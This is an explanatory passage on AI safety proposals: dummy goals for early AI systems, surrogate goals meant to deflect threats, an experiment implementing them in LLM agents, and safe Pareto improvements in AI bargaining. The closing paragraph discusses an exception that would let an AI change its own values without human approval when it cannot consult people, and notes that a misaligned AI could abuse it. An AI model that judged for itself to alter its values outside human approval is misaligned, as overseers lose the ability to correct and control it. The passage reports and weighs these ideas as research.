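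Gloor suggests that developers who take few precautions test early AI systems with "dummy goals", in case one unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. A dummy goal should be easy to program, provide problems that let researchers measure progress, and lead to a decent outcome if the AI took over. Programming tests, which developers already use, meet the first two conditions, but there is little reason to think they meet the third. Gloor also expects it to be hard to interest such developers in the idea.

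### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is much like Yudkowsky's decoy, but its main purpose is to redirect threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann gives an example with two agents. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, so the change doesn't protect her money, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

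People can't easily change what they care about, but developers could give an AI a surrogate goal from the start, so that its rivals would have less reason to use humans as hostages.

Baumann doesn't think Yudkowsky's point about deletion rules out surrogate goals. An AI could also want to keep its surrogate goal for its own sake, though it is unclear how to build this in without blocking useful changes. Alternatively, it could use a decision theory that chooses the best policy in advance instead of the best action at each moment. If the best policy includes taking threats about the sphere seriously, the AI would do so without changing its goals.

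A harder problem is making the threatener prefer to target the surrogate goal. Suppose a rival company tells Bob to leave a market or it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob gives his AI agent the surrogate goal of preventing the rival from burning $100, which should cost the rival as much as the advertisements. But if the rival secretly owns a newspaper and can run the advertisements for $20, it will still threaten to run them. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann suggests making threats against the surrogate goal more attractive, but that would also make extortion more profitable.

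Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. Their most reliable method overall had three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. The model decides whether a situation contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat.
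3. The model decides how to respond to the rewritten threat.

The last step hides from the model that the original threat was only to burn money, so the model can't dismiss the threat as harmless. Across 101 scenarios, the three-step method and extra training both worked much better than telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal. In 1,216 other situations, where money might burn without any threat, the three-step method changed the models' decisions by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% after extra training.

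The tests used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. The tests are good evidence that an AI agent can follow a surrogate goal in simple cases. They don't show that a rival would believe the goal is real or choose to threaten it, because the scenarios specified the threats.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes surrogate goals as one of a wider class of changes to bargaining that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. Another is an agreement to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This would prevent suffering only if nothing in the simulation could suffer.

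DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. One AI might refuse to use them because the other might demand more once failed negotiations do less harm. Two AIs might also commit to their demands too early. If each locked its successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing the other's commitment, the two demands could not both be met.

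An ordinary safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could also stop it from adopting a surrogate goal. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, and a misaligned AI could abuse it. Building in the surrogate goal from the start would avoid the need for an exception, but developers would then have to choose it before they knew what threats the AI would face.
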